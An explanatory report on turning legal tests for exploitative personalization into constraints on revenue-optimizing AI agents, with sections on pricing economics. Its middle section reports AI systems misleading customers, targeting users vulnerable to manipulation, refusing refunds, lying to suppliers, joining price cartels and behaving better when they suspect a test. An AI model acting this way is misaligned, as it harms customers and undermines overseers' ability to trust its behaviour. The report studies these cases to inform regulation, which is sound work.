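# Can legal tests for exploitative personalization constrain AI agents that maximize revenue?

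## What does it mean to turn a legal test into a constraint on an AI agent?

Companies that sell online use software to decide what each customer sees, such as the price, the offer, the order of products and the wording of a reminder. Personalization means fitting these choices to data about the customer. Much of it is harmless, as when a streaming service opens in the viewer's language. It becomes a problem when a company uses this data to take advantage of people, for instance by charging more to someone who seems unlikely to shop around.

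Regulators in the European Union, the United States and China all have legal tests for when such personalization is unfair. In August 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, released a draft policy for comment, *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026). In November the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed a Digital Fairness Act, the subject of its *Making your online experience fairer* (2026).

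A court that applies one of these tests looks back at what a company did, hears both sides and decides. But companies increasingly leave pricing to revenue-optimizing agents. A revenue-optimizing agent is software that chooses prices, offers, messages or screens for customers, and that a company has trained or instructed to raise revenue or profit. Such an agent can make millions of choices before a court looks at any of them. This is why there is interest in applying the legal test earlier, inside the agent, as a constraint, a condition the agent must meet however much revenue it loses by doing so. For that, somebody has to turn the test into a specification, a statement of required behavior exact enough to check a system against.

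Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, survey research on turning legal tests into constraints on AI agents, which they call "legal alignment". They distinguish it from ordinary regulation, which puts duties on the companies that build and use AI, and do not propose it as a substitute. One of their examples is an AI system that markets a product without making fraudulent claims about it, whether or not fraud law applies to the software itself. They regard compliance with the law as the minimum for good behavior.

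### An example agent and its task

Take an agent that sells a subscription online. It chooses each customer's price, the order in which the plans appear, the wording of messages, and the number of steps a customer must go through to cancel. The company wants revenue, and the law sets limits. Researchers in safe reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, with limits on harm) have a standard way of writing such a task, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. For the subscription agent it becomes:

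$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_i(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\, c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i,\quad i=1,\dots,m$$

The agent maximizes expected revenue while keeping the expected cost under each rule at or below that rule's limit. The symbols are defined below.

- $\pi$ is the policy, the agent's whole way of acting: for every situation, the probability of each possible action.
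- $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, everything the agent has on record about the customer and the visit at that moment.
- $a_t$ is the action the agent takes, such as showing a price of €12 or listing the premium plan first.
- $r(s_t,a_t)$ is the revenue that the action brings in.
- $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later amounts count for less than present ones.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average outcome when the agent follows $\pi$.
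- $c_i(s_t,a_t)$ is the cost under rule $i$. It need not be money. It can be 1 when the action breaks the rule and 0 when it does not, or a graded measure of harm.
- $C_i(\pi)$ is the expected total of those costs, $d_i$ is the limit for rule $i$, and $m$ is the number of rules.

Setting the limit $d_i$ above zero can permit some breaches. Suppose that $c_i$ is 1 whenever the agent shows a customer a false countdown clock, and that the limit works out at 0.01 per customer. With 100,000 customers, the agent can deceive about a thousand of them and still satisfy the constraint. A limit of zero rules this out, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if breaches never happen. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a stricter form of constraint, which has to hold at every step instead of on average. They note that it is hard for learning systems to satisfy, and that engineers often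 enforce it with an external filter.

A constraint also differs from a fine. If the company only subtracts a fixed penalty from the agent's reward for each breach, the agent still gains from any breach that earns more than the penalty. A later section covers how to train an agent to obey the limits.

Without the legal constraint, the agent will exploit customers whenever doing so earns more. Suppose 1,000 customers a month set out to cancel a €10 plan. With one-click cancellation, they all leave. With six screens, 200 of them give up and pay for another month, which brings in €2,000, while complaints and lost sign-ups cost the company €500. The six screens come out €1,500 ahead, so an optimizer that finds them will keep them. It can do this without ill will or any concept of exploitation, because unwanted payments look the same as wanted ones in the revenue figures. If complaints and lost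 sign-ups had cost €2,500, the same agent would have chosen one-click cancellation.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of the point in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people value several attributes of the world that depend on shared, limited resources, so lowering one attribute makes it possible to raise another. An AI system receives an objective that includes only some of these attributes. If its optimization converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. Their example is a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but reward the system only for the first two, which are easier to measure. Total value rises for a while, levels off and then falls.

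The model concerns designers who fail to write down everything they care about. A subscription seller may not care about its customers' interests, but the proof still applies because the reason for the omission doesn't matter. The proof does require a trade-off between revenue and those interests. Where clear prices and easy cancellation bring in more revenue than they lose, leaving customers' interests out of the objective does no harm.

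### Pricing, steering and dark patterns

People often confuse four practices that the law treats differently. A personalized price is one that a seller sets for a person using data about that person; US campaigners and lawmakers often call this "surveillance pricing". Under the FTC's definition, the seller uses personal data to estimate the most a customer would pay for a product, known as willingness to pay, and sets the price accordingly. One example in the FTC's draft policy is a shopper who thinks they are getting a loyalty discount when the price is actually higher, based on data about disposable income. Sellers can also use less intimate data. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) cites Shiller's 2020 finding that browsing histories alone are highly effective for estimating what people will pay.

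Dynamic prices change with supply, demand or time, but are the same for everyone at a given moment. A ride costs more in a neighborhood where many people want cars and few drivers are available, and the FTC treats this as ordinary market variation. The FTC also treats insurance and credit separately, where the price has to reflect the individual's risk.

Steering changes which products or options a customer sees, or their order, without changing prices. The subscription agent steers customers who rarely scroll when it shows them the annual premium plan at the top and the cheap monthly plan at the bottom.

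A dark pattern, which EU texts also call "deceptive design", is an interface design that leads people into choices they would not otherwise make. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) describes a shop that adds an extra service to the customer's cart and hopes the customer won't notice at checkout. Another type is obstruction, which makes a task harder than it needs to be, as the six cancellation screens do. A shop can use a dark pattern on every customer without personal data, but an agent with data on which customers give up easily can use it on only those customers.

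An older classification from economics covers only prices and distinguishes three degrees of price discrimination. If one customer would pay up to €12 for the subscription and another up to €20, and extra subscribers cost the seller nothing, the seller's best single price is €12. It earns €24 and leaves the second customer with €8 of consumer surplus, the product's worth to the customer minus the price paid. Under first-degree discrimination, the seller charges each person the most they will pay, so it earns €32 and the surplus disappears. Under second-degree discrimination, everyone sees the same menu, such as a basic and a premium plan, and customers sort themselves by what they pick. Under third-degree discrimination, the seller sets a price for each recognizable group, such as students. As data make the groups smaller, third-degree discrimination approaches first-degree. The FTC points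 out that real sellers estimate willingness to pay imperfectly and usually face competitors, so perfect first-degree discrimination is mostly theoretical. Whether customers as a whole gain or lose from imperfect discrimination depends on the market, as a later section explains.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, which fix in advance what counts as a breach, from standards, which leave that to be decided case by case. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (2025) gives the example of driving, where a 55 mph limit is a rule and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analyzed the difference in terms of costs. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them afterward.

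In EU consumer law, *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, combines a broad standard with specific rules. Its general clause forbids unfair practices, and courts apply it case by case. The outcome depends largely on whether a practice causes material distortion, which means that it impairs an informed decision and leads consumers to a choice they would not otherwise have made. The directive also has a blacklist of practices that are unlawful in all circumstances, such as displaying a trust mark without authorization. The proposed Digital Fairness Act would likewise combine a general ban on interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers with a new blacklist of deceptive designs, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The American test of unfairness is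 purely a standard. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh.

For the subscription agent, the trust-mark entry can be written almost directly as code. The agent checks whether the company holds the authorization and, if it does not, never shows the mark. In the formula, $c_i$ is 1 for showing the mark and $d_i$ is 0. *Law Informs Code* (2022) describes how engineers can add simple rules like this to an automated system without changing the part that learns.

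A legal standard is hard to turn into a constraint, partly because of its vocabulary. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that words such as "reasonable" and "material" are vague on purpose, to leave room for context and changing social norms; the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this the open texture of law. An agent must also act now, and *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) observes that it faces high uncertainty about whether a later judgment will find that the act met the standard. Material distortion adds another problem because it compares the choice a customer made with the choice the same customer would have made on a fair screen, and the agent observes only the first. It can estimate the difference across groups by showing them different screens, but it cannot observe the difference for any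 one person.

Rules are easier to compute, but not as easy as they look. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently translated the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act into a formal logic of duties and exceptions. They had no rule exactly in common. Counting rules with the same meaning but different forms as matches raised agreement to only 3%. Even laws meant to be enforced automatically can be hard to compute. In *When logic lays down the law*, Jespersen, de Almeida Borges and colleagues (2018) examined one such law, a European road transport regulation, and found fundamental flaws, including open-ended definitions.

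*Law Informs Code* proposes that an AI system learn legal standards from past court decisions, so that it doesn't need a new ruling for each act. *Closing the Loop* (2026) adds that a machine can verify parts of an open-textured argument, such as whether it covers every required factor and whether each step follows from the last. It also holds that much legal practice is determinate once the facts are settled. Both ideas seem sound for a system that advises a lawyer. They are harder to apply to a revenue-optimizing agent, because it gains from any mistake in the learned standard that permits something profitable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) reviews the literature on this effect, known as Goodhart's law, in which optimizing a measure makes it diverge from the goal it was meant to represent.

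An agent that maximizes revenue may also find ways around specific rules. If a rule forbids more than three cancellation screens, the agent may learn to build three very long ones. A blacklist covers only the practices its drafters foresaw, which is the usual argument for keeping a general clause as a backstop. The Digital Fairness Act would also let the Commission add practices to the blacklist without new legislation.

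### What a specification needs

A legal test can serve as a specification for the subscription agent if it has four things: defined inputs, a decidable condition, a threshold, and someone who can check it. These are the criteria for assessing each legal test in the later sections. A hypothetical rule that illustrates them is that cancelling may take no more screens than signing up did.

The inputs are the facts to which the test is applied. The agent must have them when it acts, and they must mean the same to everyone who applies the test. Two screen counts qualify once there is an agreed definition of a screen, but "vulnerable customer" qualifies only once somebody states which data show vulnerability. Another problem is proxies, which are measurable quantities or permitted data fields that stand in for ones that are hard to measure or forbidden. For example, an agent barred from using income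 may get much the same information from a postcode. An agent that sells across borders also needs a more basic input, which is whose law applies. Kolt and colleagues suggest using location data and legal agreements to determine this, and want evaluations of whether AI systems identify the applicable law correctly.

A condition is decidable if a procedure can determine, in every case, whether it is met. The $c_i$ in the formula are decidable conditions. Comparing two counts is decidable, but whether an injury was "reasonably avoidable" is decidable only if someone first replaces that phrase with something narrower. We then have to ask how much of the law's meaning the replacement loses.

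The threshold, $d_i$, is clear in the invented rule, where one screen too many is a breach. "Substantial injury" has no numerical threshold, so an engineer who sets one is making a legal decision. Someone must also decide how certain to be that the agent will stay within the limit. Kolt and colleagues list two options, a probabilistic specification and a formal guarantee.

Last, someone must be able to obtain the inputs and rerun the test without relying on the company's optimizer. Anyone with a trial account can count cancellation screens, for example. A ban on using browsing history to set prices could meet the first three needs and still fail this one, because a customer sees a price of €14 but not the data used to set it.

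## Do AI systems exploit customers when they are optimized for revenue or approval?

The subscription agent that kept its six cancellation screens was an invented example. Since 2024, researchers have run experiments on real AI systems with similar goals and no legal constraint. Many of those systems, but not all, misled, steered or shortchanged people.

An AI system might exploit customers for three reasons. Its training may have rewarded results that exploitation improves, a company may have instructed it to maximize profit or push a product, or it may be reproducing sales habits from marketing text in its training data without being told to. The cause matters when designing a constraint, because rewriting an agent's instructions may do little to change behavior that its training rewarded.

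### Training on sales and approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon. Each model wrote two pitches per product, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, playing 20 customers with different life stories, picked the pitch each customer preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning pitches. In a second version, they also trained it to predict what the customers had thought of each pitch. To test the models, they had GPT-4o compare pitches for 1,024 new products with the product descriptions and flag any misrepresentation, a category they based on the US federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

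After the second kind of training, Llama beat its untrained version in about 56% of comparisons, and the share of flagged pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. One pitch described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou report the change as a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which amounts to about three more pitches in a thousand. They ran the check three times, and the untrained model scored 1.76%, 2.54% and 2.54%, against 2.73%, 2.54% and 2.54% for the trained one. Nearly all of the increase comes from the untrained model's single low score of 1.76%. Qwen's flagged share rose more, from 0.91% to 1.43% after the first kind of training, but its sales hardly improved. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model was learning to deceive because deception increases sales.

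The evidence is stronger in a repeat of the experiment, where the simulated customers had an age, income and education level instead of a life story. The share of Llama's pitches that were flagged rose from 2.44% to 3.58% after training, and every check of the trained model flagged a larger share than any check of the untrained one. El and Zou also showed pairs of pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 cases. So pitches that persuade simulated customers can persuade real ones too, though this doesn't show that the false claims made them persuasive.

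When El and Zou rewarded the models for the popularity of their social media posts, the share of posts with disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% for Qwen but fell from 7.78% to 5.53% for Llama.

An earlier experiment is more worrying for personalization. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, the equivalent of a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target those users while behaving appropriately with everyone else. If the subscription agent did the same, it would show six cancellation screens to the one customer in fifty who gives up easily and let the rest cancel with one click. Someone testing the site with an ordinary account would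 probably see nothing wrong.

*Moloch's Bargain* extended this line of work from approval to sales, but it could not have detected such targeting, because all 20 customers read the same pitches. In Williams and Carroll's experiment, the researchers decided that some users would be vulnerable. Their result shows that training can lead a model to find such people if they exist and reveal their vulnerability, but it can't show how common they are among real customers or how easily a model would recognize them.

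### Instructions to promote a product

The best evidence from real people concerns steering customers. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of about 5,500. The researchers designated a random fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each version of the shop had about 400 participants.

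| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, no persuasion | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot instructed to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

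The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were in fact promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. The sponsored books were picked at random, so on average they suited the reader no better than the rest, and the 34-point gap between the second and third rows measures the effect of the instruction to persuade. The five models did not differ significantly, and the warning and labels did not significantly reduce the number of people who chose a sponsored book.

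Without being told which methods to use, the models praised the sponsored books, tailored the pitch to the reader, and described the other books flatly or with caveats. Readers were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model played down the alternatives, although Salvi and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation. Outright fabrication was rare, though about 3 percentage points more common for sponsored books than for others, so a rule against false claims would not have prevented most of this persuasion.

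It is less clear that the participants were worse off. When Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 in place of the book, about a third kept the book, with no significant difference between the versions. After learning which books were sponsored, about 5 percentage points fewer kept theirs in the three persuasion versions. The stakes were also low, since nobody was spending their own money. People may resist more when buying a laptop or taking out a loan.

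### Instructions to maximize profit

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents by having them run businesses, gives its agents a broader task. In its *Vending-Bench 2* simulation, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine in San Francisco for a year. The company tells the model that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance at the end. Unhappy customers write to demand refunds, and the model decides whether to pay.

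Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 avoided paying refunds. According to the website Claude World, its end-of-year review listed "Refund Avoidance" as a strategy that had saved hundreds of dollars, and its final balance was about $8,000. Its successor, Opus 4.7, received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had the same goal, also received hundreds and paid them all. The instruction to maximize profit therefore doesn't fully explain the refusals. Differences in how the two companies trained their models probably matter as well, but the benchmark results aren't enough to identify which ones.

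It is also unclear how much the models earned from misconduct. When each ran a machine alone, GPT-5.5 made about $7,500 and Opus 4.7 about $10,900, but GPT-5.5 made more when they competed at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra never lied and finished with $15,515, the highest balance of any model. These models differ in many ways besides honesty, such as how well they negotiate. A better-controlled test would run the same model twice, once with refunds compulsory.

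Newer models have not consistently behaved better. Opus 4.8 improved on its predecessors, but Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive negotiating returned in the next Claude model it covers. The Japanese site TechFeed reported that Opus 5, tested in July 2026, ignored complaints that should have led to refunds but, unlike Opus 4.6, did not falsely promise them. In September, Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 had stopped joining price cartels but still refused refunds, and that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper counterpart to Astra, became the first GPT model Andon Labs had seen lie to suppliers.

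Much of the deceit in these runs targeted suppliers and rival sellers. The evidence about customers mainly concerns refunds. It doesn't cover personalized prices, because the machine charges everyone the same.

### Habits learned from text

In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the lower figures to a new supplier as what its previous distributor had charged. Nobody had told it how to bargain with suppliers, or told the bookshop chatbots to disparage the other books. A plausible explanation is that the models learned such tactics from sales and negotiation writing, and use them when they have a goal that calls for them.

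None of these experiments isolates that cause. To do so, researchers would need to observe a model with neither a sales reward nor an instruction to sell. Salvi and colleagues came closest with the chatbot that merely listed sponsored books first. It described sponsored and other books in almost indistinguishable language, which suggests that the habit doesn't appear without a reason to persuade. But this chatbot used the catalog's original descriptions, which left little room for sales talk.

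The benchmark *DarkBench* (2025) takes another approach and tests chatbots directly for dark patterns. Its creators acknowledge that their choice of patterns and prompt design may reflect their assumptions about how a chatbot should treat people. A model's score therefore depends partly on those assumptions, which makes it harder to use as a legal threshold.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) covers companion apps already on the market, which offer users an artificial friend or partner. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who chats and then says goodbye, and they sent its messages to apps including Character.ai, Talkie and PolyBuzz. Human coders identified six manipulative tactics in the replies. In one, the companion implied that the user's leaving would hurt it, and in another it pressed the user with questions. An app that earns more when people stay longer has a reason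 to encourage such replies. The replies alone don't show whether the cause is training for engagement, the operator's instructions, or imitation of how people talk when they don't want someone to leave.

### Are these results artifacts of artificial prompts?

Some people doubt that such tests predict much about real businesses. Vending-Bench gives the agents no goal except money, and they sometimes realize that the customers are simulated. Andon Labs noted in *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* that a model can rationalize its misconduct if it thinks no real person is affected. The AI ethicist Henry Shevlin, interviewed for Sky News' *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), thought public chatbots were less likely to behave this way because developers put them through final rounds of testing and training first. Anthropic's own audit of Opus 5 was also more favorable than the Vending-Bench results. According to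 TechFeed, the company found less deceptive behavior in Opus 5 than in its other recent models, five days before Andon Labs published its results.

Shevlin's argument is weaker than it looks, because Andon Labs runs models that have already had their final training, through the same paid interfaces that businesses use. Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson also rejects the idea that a model is safe if it misbehaves only when it knows it is in a simulation. Nobody has established that AI models can reliably tell a benchmark from a real business, as people can tell a video game from real life.

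A model can also look better than it is if it suspects that it is being tested. When Opus 4.8 turned down a price-fixing deal, it reasoned that colluding was "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited ethics and integrity in similar situations. If a model behaves well mainly because it expects a penalty, it may behave worse in a real shop where it expects none.

The objection is weakest against the bookshop experiment, because its customers were real and an advertiser would want the agent to promote sponsored products. For the vending machine, the objection seems partly right. A real company would usually give its agent a refund policy, and it would lose more money by refusing every refund than a simulated company does, because customers would leave or dispute card payments. But a company that cares only about revenue could still leave out a refund policy, and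 GPT-5.5 shows that a model can pay refunds without one.

AI agents that have run real shops have mostly been too generous to customers rather than exploiting them. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes agents that regularly put pleasing customers ahead of profit, none of which made a meaningful profit. At The Wall Street Journal, journalists talked a shop agent into giving away a PlayStation 5, a live fish and the rest of its stock, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026). Customers can still lose out when an agent is incompetent. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* recounts that an older Claude model running a vending machine in Anthropic's office promised refunds and never processed them.

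These shops are weak evidence about current models, which are far more capable. In the newest real-world test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* (published in December 2026), Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five online businesses with real money. All 15 lost money over 77 hours, and together they made 12 sales, too few to judge how the agents treat customers. The agents also had less freedom to exploit anyone than the vending machine agents did, because the rules listed in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) included easy refunds and a ban on contacting strangers to sell to them.

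## When do personalized prices harm consumers?

Economists have studied personalized prices since at least 1920, when Arthur Pigou analyzed price discrimination by a monopolist. The main lesson is that the same prices can harm consumers in one market but not in another.

Two hypothetical markets each have ten customers and one seller, whose product costs $20 a unit to supply. In market A, five customers would pay up to $100 and five up to $40. In market B, two would pay up to $100 and eight up to $40. The table compares the seller's most profitable single price with the prices set by an agent that knows exactly the most each customer would pay.

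| | Prices | Units sold | Profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market A, single price | $100 | 5 | $400 | $0 |
| Market A, personalized | $100 and $40 | 10 | $500 | $0 |
| Market B, single price | $40 | 10 | $200 | $120 |
| Market B, personalized | $100 and $40 | 10 | $320 | $0 |

In market A, a single price of $40 would earn only $200, so the seller charges $100 and five people don't buy. Personalized pricing lets the seller sell to them at $40. Nobody is worse off, but the customers don't gain either, because each pays exactly what the product is worth to them. In market B, a single price of $100 would earn only $160, so the seller charges everyone $40, and the two customers willing to pay $100 each keep $60 of surplus. Personalized pricing moves that $120 to the seller without increasing sales.

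The agent charges the same two prices in both markets. Whether those prices harm anyone depends on what the seller would have charged without the data.

### What a single seller can do with imperfect data

Real sellers have imperfect data, so they sort customers into groups and set a price for each group. *The Limits of Price Discrimination* (Bergemann, Brooks and Morris, 2015) proves that, when there is only one seller, every combination of consumer surplus and profit within three limits is possible under some way of sorting the customers. Consumer surplus can't fall below zero, because nobody pays more than the product is worth to them. Profit can't fall below what a single price would earn, because the seller could always ignore the data. And the two together can't exceed the total gains from trade, which are what the product is worth to everyone who values it above cost, minus the cost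 of supplying them.

In market A, the total gains from trade are $500 and the seller can always make $400, so consumers can gain between $0 and $100 in total. They benefit from some errors in the agent's data. Suppose the agent mistakes one of the $100 customers for a $40 customer. In the resulting group of six, a price of $40 earns $120 and a price of $100 earns only $80, so the agent charges them $40. The other four customers pay $100. Profit rises from $400 to $440, and the misjudged customer keeps $60. Bergemann and colleagues give a general method for sorting customers in the way that is best for consumers, which is to put as many high-value customers into each low-price group as possible without making the seller raise the price.

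Consumers in market B can't gain as a whole, because the single price of $40 already reaches everyone. But imperfect data can hurt them while barely helping the seller. Suppose the agent can't tell five of the $40 customers from the two $100 customers. Charging that group of seven $100 yields a profit of $160, while charging them $40 yields $140, so the agent charges $100 and the five $40 customers don't buy. The other three customers pay $40. Profit rises by $20, consumers lose their entire $120 surplus, and sales fall from ten to five.

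The theorem shows which outcomes are possible, but not how likely they are. Bergemann and colleagues imagine an internet company that releases its data to sellers in the way that is best for consumers. A revenue-optimizing agent would instead look for the way of sorting consumers that earns the most revenue, which in both markets leaves them with no surplus. (Kuwahara's *A Note on 'The Limits of Price Discrimination'* (2026) corrects a technical claim in the original paper about groups that each face one fixed price, and proposes a new definition to repair it.)

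Even in market A, personalized prices can cause harm if customers have limited budgets, because the five new buyers together spend $200 that they might have spent elsewhere. *Monopolistic personalized pricing with a data advantage and cross-market harm* (Matsushima, 2026) models this effect and shows that personalized prices in one market can reduce demand for a traditional seller in another.

### When competition protects customers

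With several sellers, what matters is how much more a customer likes one product than the next best. Rhodes and Zhou (2024), in *Personalized Pricing and Competition*, model sellers who all know what every customer thinks of every product. A customer whose favorite is worth more to them than it costs to supply then pays

$$p = c + v_1 - \max(c, v_2)$$

where $c$ is the cost of supplying a unit, $v_1$ is what the customer's favorite product is worth to them, and $v_2$ is what the next best is worth. Suppose a customer values one seller's headphones at $100 and a rival's at $90, and each pair costs $20 to supply. The rival would go as low as $20, which would leave the customer with $70 of surplus, so the favorite seller can charge no more than $30. Someone who values the first pair at $100 but has no use for the rival's pays the full $100.

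Personalized prices tend to help flexible customers and hurt those set on one product. The customers who lose are not necessarily rich. Rhodes and Zhou point out that people willing to pay a lot for either product are often well off, and that they get some of the lowest prices because firms compete for them.

Whether personalized prices harm customers as a whole depends on how many would buy if each seller charged a single price. An influential 1988 model by Jacques-François Thisse and Xavier Vives has two sellers and assumes that everybody buys. In it, every customer pays the same or less under personalized prices, because each seller makes low-priced offers to the other's customers. Rhodes and Zhou found that, contrary to this model, some customers usually pay more. But they proved under fairly general conditions that customers still gain in total and sellers lose, provided that everyone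 would also have bought at single prices.

Personalized prices from competing sellers can harm consumers when single prices would leave many people without the product. One reason is that these sellers pass on all of a cost increase under personalized prices, but only part of it under single prices. Another is that when costs are high, more customers find only one product worth buying, and its seller can charge them what a monopolist would. In simulations with two sellers, personalized prices harmed consumers once single prices would have excluded about 18%, 24% or 29% of them, depending on the distribution of their valuations. Under a fourth distribution, personalized prices harmed consumers whenever single prices would have excluded anyone.

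This makes simple rules of thumb unreliable. Everyone in market B bought at the single price, so personalizing prices could only hurt them. When sellers compete, however, everyone already buying suggests that personalized prices would benefit consumers.

The benefit also depends on rivals having the data. Rhodes and Zhou show that when only some sellers can personalize, consumers can be worse off than if all or none could. Rivals' software must also differ. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (2025) proves that, in its model, consumer welfare falls as two sellers' algorithms become more alike, because customers do better with two different offers. That would matter if many shops rented the same pricing agent. Customers also have to compare offers. Marstaller (2026), in *Privacy in Search Markets*, studies sellers who personalize according to how hard a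 customer finds it to shop around, and the welfare effects depend on how that difficulty varies across customers.

### Customers who control their data

Ali, Lewis and Vasserman (2022), in *Voluntary Disclosure and Personalized Pricing*, examined when giving people control over their data works as a remedy. They assumed that customers can prove what they disclose and that sellers draw conclusions when customers don't disclose something.

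If a customer facing a monopolist can only reveal everything or nothing, as with a "do not track" switch, control over their data never helps them. A customer who reveals everything pays their full valuation. If others reveal themselves, the seller may conclude that anyone who stays silent is hiding a high valuation, and charge them more. In the worst case, everybody reveals everything and the seller takes the entire surplus.

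Partial disclosure can help consumers. Suppose a product costs nothing to supply and customers' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100. The seller's most profitable single price is $50, and half of customers buy. Now suppose customers can prove which range their valuation falls in, but not the exact amount. Those above $50 still pay $50. The seller's best price is $25 for customers who prove they are between $25 and $50, $12.50 for those between $12.50 and $25, and so on. Nobody faces a higher price than before, and almost everyone below $50 gains. Student discounts work similarly, since a university certifies a student's status but not their exact budget.

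When sellers compete, even an all-or-nothing choice about disclosure can benefit customers, provided they can make it separately for each seller. Flexible customers reveal their preferences to every seller and get competing offers. Customers who strongly prefer one seller hide their preferences from that seller and reveal them to its rivals. This is hard for shoppers, who would need to know which sellers have power over them. Ali and colleagues also consider sellers who already hold some data, such as past purchases. Customers can still get a better deal, but only if they can tailor their disclosures to what the seller knows.

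### The ZipRecruiter experiment

The best-known field evidence comes from ZipRecruiter, an American website that charges employers a monthly subscription to find job candidates. In 2015 it let University of Chicago economists Dubé and Misra run randomized price experiments on its smaller new customers, typically firms with fewer than 50 employees. *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2022) reports the results.

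ZipRecruiter's usual price for these firms was $99 a month. In the first experiment, 7,867 prospective customers each saw one of ten prices between $19 and $399, chosen at random. Raising the price from $99 to $199 reduced subscriptions by only a quarter. Dubé and Misra used the results to train a model that predicted a firm's response to price from what the firm had entered when registering, such as its state, the type of job and the benefits offered. They used no browsing data.

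According to the model, the best single price was $327, which would raise revenue per prospective customer by 55% over the $99 price. Personalized prices would add another 19%. The recommended personalized prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, and about a quarter were above $399, the highest price tested. ZipRecruiter's managers would not go above $499, partly for fear of losing goodwill. With that cap, personalizing would add 8% instead of 19%.

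The second experiment tested the capped prices on new customers.

| Price shown | Share who subscribed | Revenue per prospective customer |
|---|---|---|
| $99 | 23% | $22.57 |
| $249 | 15% | $37.79 |
| Personalized, up to $499 | 15% | $41.59 |

Personalized prices earned about 10% more than the $249 price, though the difference was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level. The results were close to the model's predictions, which makes its other estimates more credible.

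Those estimates include the effect on customers, which an experiment can't measure directly. Without the cap, personalizing reduced total consumer surplus by 25% compared with a single price of $327. Customers lost about $24 per prospective subscriber, and ZipRecruiter gained less than $8. Although 63% of customers would have paid less than $327, they gained less in total than the others lost. With the cap, consumer surplus fell by only 2%. No customer in either version would have paid less than the original $99.

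These customers were businesses. Small companies hiring part-time staff tended to gain, while larger ones offering full-time jobs with good benefits tended to lose. Gains and losses might fall quite differently among households, for instance if the people who look least sensitive to price are those with no time to compare shops. CCIA, a technology industry association, cites what appears to be this experiment as showing that most "individual consumers" pay less under personalization, but the experiment doesn't support that claim.

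### Newer evidence from taxi riders

*Does Personalized Pricing Improve or Harm Welfare?*, published in Microeconomic Insights, summarizes a later study by Nicholas Buchholz and four colleagues that appeared in *Econometrica* in May 2025. They analyzed 1.9 million real ride requests from 114,000 riders on Liftago, a Prague taxi platform where drivers bid for each trip and riders choose between the bids. Because the same riders appeared many times, they could estimate how much each would pay to avoid waiting. They then simulated what would happen if the platform set prices itself.

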